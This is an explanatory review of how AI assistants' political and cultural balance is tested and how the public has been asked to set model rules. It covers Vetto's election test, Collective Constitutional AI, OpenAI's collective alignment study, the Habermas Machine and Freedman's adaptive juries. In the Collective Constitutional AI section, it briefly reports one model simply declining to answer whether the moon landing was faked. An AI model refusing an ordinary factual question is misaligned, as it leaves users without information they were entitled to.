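The testing company Vetto has designed a test around Brazil's 2026 election. Simulated users press a model to take a side, using direct questions, leading questions and emotional appeals. The model has to decline without hinting at a preference, and to give a reason based on principle instead of just calling the topic sensitive. Vetto runs the models without system prompts, so the test measures their default behaviour, not that of finished apps. It also concentrates on endorsements, which are only one way to favour a side.

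Cultural balance is harder to test than party politics because there are often no two opposing camps to compare. OpenAI's prompts cover gender roles and parenting, but as disputes between American liberals and conservatives. A secular reply to the mourner who wanted a spiritual one would probably pass all three kinds of test, because the assistant would give every bereaved user the same advice, express no political opinion and show no partisan slant.

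## Trials that ask the public to set the rules or find agreement

In most tests of an assistant's balance, a company or research team decides what counts as balanced. Three projects involved the public instead. Two asked people how a chatbot should behave, and the third used a language model to draft political statements that people who disagreed could all endorse.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

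Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by *Constitutional AI*, in which a model compares answers using a written list of principles called a constitution. A small group of developers chose that list. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had the public write another. Five of the paper's seven authors worked at Anthropic.

The team recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region but not necessarily by race. It excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. The team supplied 21 example statements to start with, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The team later removed duplicates and unusable submissions, leaving 275 of 1,127 statements.

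Polis then divided the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The team scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

The team kept the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) would just miss. After merging similar statements, the team reworded them as instructions for choosing between answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

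About half the ideas in the public's list matched ones in Anthropic's list. The public's list put more weight on impartiality, on answers that are easy to understand, and on adapting to people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored about equally well on language and maths tests, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer.

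On OpinionQA, however, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans of every political leaning. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused to give opinions more often, in line with the public's principles on impartiality. People may want a model to follow rules they support without echoing their views, so a low similarity score doesn't show that a model fails to do what the public wants.

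The participants mostly agreed with one another. For the median statement, the gap between the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" was 75 percentage points. But broad principles are easy to support, and two people could both vote for "respectful" and still disagree about whether a respectful reply to the mourner mentions God. The team left the model to resolve conflicts between principles and had no direct measure of how closely it followed the principles.

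### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company compared that document with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the USA, and all had to be able to read English.

Participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI generated three of the answers to cover different realistic opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o, much as Community Alignment combined varied answers with a default one. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had trained the model on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

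The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned them into proposed changes, which went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a repost of the announcement, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or demographic group.

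Many participants also wanted more freedom to tailor political content, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, but the company put this off until it had worked out safeguards.

OpenAI therefore took advice from the public but made the decisions itself. It had a fair reason to be cautious, since people who judge one answer at a time can't see what mass targeting would do to an election. But it didn't ask participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant. It also concentrated on preferences the crowd shared and left disagreements to future research, which might lead to several default settings instead of one. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

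### A machine that drafts group statements

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system the Habermas Machine after him. They tested it on 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
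2. A language model drafts possible group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks which ones to show.
3. The members rank the drafts they see, then write private criticisms of the winner.
4. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members vote again.

In 75 other groups, one member acted as the mediator, after being given some training and promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but members still agreed with them more after the team controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer, though no better at including the minority's view. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

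Tessler and colleagues measured division by the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed. The gap is 20 points in a three-to-two split and 60 in a four-to-one split. It grew by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In the first set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions didn't move closer together. In an exploratory analysis, convergence was similar when the human mediator's statement won, so mediation may matter more than whether a machine does it.

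The team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

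Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private exchanges with a machine give people no chance to build relationships. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, likewise argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation.

### What happens to a persistent minority

Some people won't change their minds, however good the process is. Suppose the 60 people who prefer secular replies and the 40 who prefer spiritual ones vote on three rules for answering bereaved users. The invented results show what would happen under three ways of counting the votes.

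| Proposed rule | Agree, of the 60 | Agree, of the 40 | Majority support | Support across groups | Proportional representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the loss first | 57 | 38 | Adopted (95%) | Adopted (0.90) | Applies to all replies |
| Leave religion out unless the user mentions it | 54 | 8 | Adopted (62%) | Rejected (0.18) | Applies to 60% of replies |
| Offer religious comfort to everyone | 9 | 38 | Rejected (47%) | Rejected (0.14) | Applies to 40% of replies |

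If a rule needs only majority support, the 40 lose whenever the two groups disagree. If it needs support from both groups, the 40 can block a rule they dislike but can't pass one that the 60 oppose. Without a rule on religion, the model follows its default behavior, which is mostly secular, so the 60 still get roughly what they wanted.

Proportional representation gives both groups a share, but no single reply can follow two contradictory rules. Halpern and colleagues point out that drawing replies from a mixture of reward models preserves a population's diversity over repeated use. This helps someone who wants many story ideas more than it helps a grieving person who asks once.

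Collective Constitutional AI is stricter than majority rule, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. A statement's score is the product of each group's agreement rate, so it can reach 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of each group agree. But this protects only the groups that the algorithm finds. Polis found two, with 708 and 386 members (more in total than the 1,002 reported participants). A dissenting 10% spread evenly across both groups could not block a statement that everyone else supported, because it would score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

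The Habermas Machine gives minority views space in the group's statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and an analysis of embeddings estimated their weight in the statements at 29% before the criticisms and 36% afterwards. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In a third of cases, people said their original opinion expressed their view better than the group's statement. They might still endorse the statement as a fair account of a disagreement. But if the group then had to vote on the voting age, the minority's extra space in the statement wouldn't change which side won.

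### Juries that change over time

Public values also shift, so a constitution goes out of date. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines an AI built in 1956 with the values of the time and used as widely as chatbots are now. Such an AI could have held back later moral change. She proposes updating models cheaply, without repeating their training.

Her method first learns a few shared dimensions of preference, then builds a personal reward model for each person by fitting their weights on those dimensions. A "jury" of these models ranks several varied answers to a prompt, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. Developers periodically survey new people, fit their weights on the same dimensions and add their models to the jury. One version drops the longest-serving jurors as new ones join.

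Freedman bounds how far such a jury can drift from the current population. The bound has three parts: errors in estimating jurors' weights, chance in who gets sampled, and staleness. If the jury combines the last ω surveys, and values move by at most δ between surveys, staleness adds at most

(ω − 1)δ / 2

A jury drawn from five surveys could be out of date by 2δ on average. Using only the latest survey avoids this, but makes the jury smaller and so more affected by chance.

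She demonstrated the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose moral weights she chose by hand. Juries from a single century picked the same answer under all four voting rules in 7 of 9 cases, while mixed-century juries did so in only 1 of 3. On gender equality, two rules most often selected the 16th-century juries' favourite, and the other two selected the 20th-century juries' favourite. Disagreement within a jury doesn't explain this by itself, because the 20th-century juries were nearly as divided as the mixed ones, yet picked the same answer to every question under all four rules. Somebody still has to choose the voting rule, and in some cases that choice decides the answer.

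Freedman presents this as a proof of concept, and it avoids the hardest step because her simulated people's preferences fit the six dimensions exactly. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights barely improved the accuracy of predictions for real annotators in Community Alignment. The error bound also measures values only along the original dimensions, so a moral concern that those dimensions can't express wouldn't count as an error.

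### Shared rules, local norms or useful disagreement

Wu and Bodhwani point out that consensus, equal weighting and helping the worst-served group reflect different moral priorities, so better measurement can't settle which to use. Researchers also disagree about whether shared rules are the right goal. A hypothetical case helps compare the alternatives. In a community where 90% of people think a daughter needs her father's permission to take a job, a 24-year-old woman asks a chatbot how to accept a job her father has forbidden.

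Setting rules by consensus may not help her. If developers polled only her community, and objectors didn't form a separate opinion group, a rule about obeying fathers could pass. If they polled the whole world, that rule and its opposite would probably both fail. *Position* (2026), subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", therefore argues that developers should first set a non-negotiable floor and allow pluralism only above it, even though this excludes many of people's real preferences. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 includes such principles, among them a commitment not to let its models be used to undermine human autonomy. That commitment counts against helping the father stop her, but it is less clear whether it would prevent a model from advising her to obey.

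Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, argue for different norms in different communities. They deny that this is relativism, because every society, whatever its norms, needs good methods of learning them, adapting them and resolving conflicts. Local knowledge could help the woman, since advice on persuading her father in terms he respects may serve her better than a lecture on autonomy. But Leibo and colleagues' main concern is to keep conflict from escalating, and a community can be peaceful because its daughters give in. Protecting her would require all communities to share one rule, a right to dissent.

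Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that disagreement can improve what developers know, so developers should avoid making perspectives uniform. In this case, the reasons given by the 10% who object would show developers that the norm is contested and whom it harms, which a majority vote would hide. This is a good argument for collecting and keeping dissent, but it doesn't determine what the chatbot should tell the woman. Her claim to choose her own work shouldn't depend on how much others learn from her objection.

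The case therefore favours protecting a minimum set of individual rights and letting local norms shape advice within those limits. Recorded dissent would help developers notice where the limits are wrong. They can be unfair: a model that treated all deference to a father as a violation of rights would fail the many adult daughters who want advice on honouring their fathers' wishes. Wu and Bodhwani ask developers to report what they rule out, who decided, and whether the limits silence some populations more than others.
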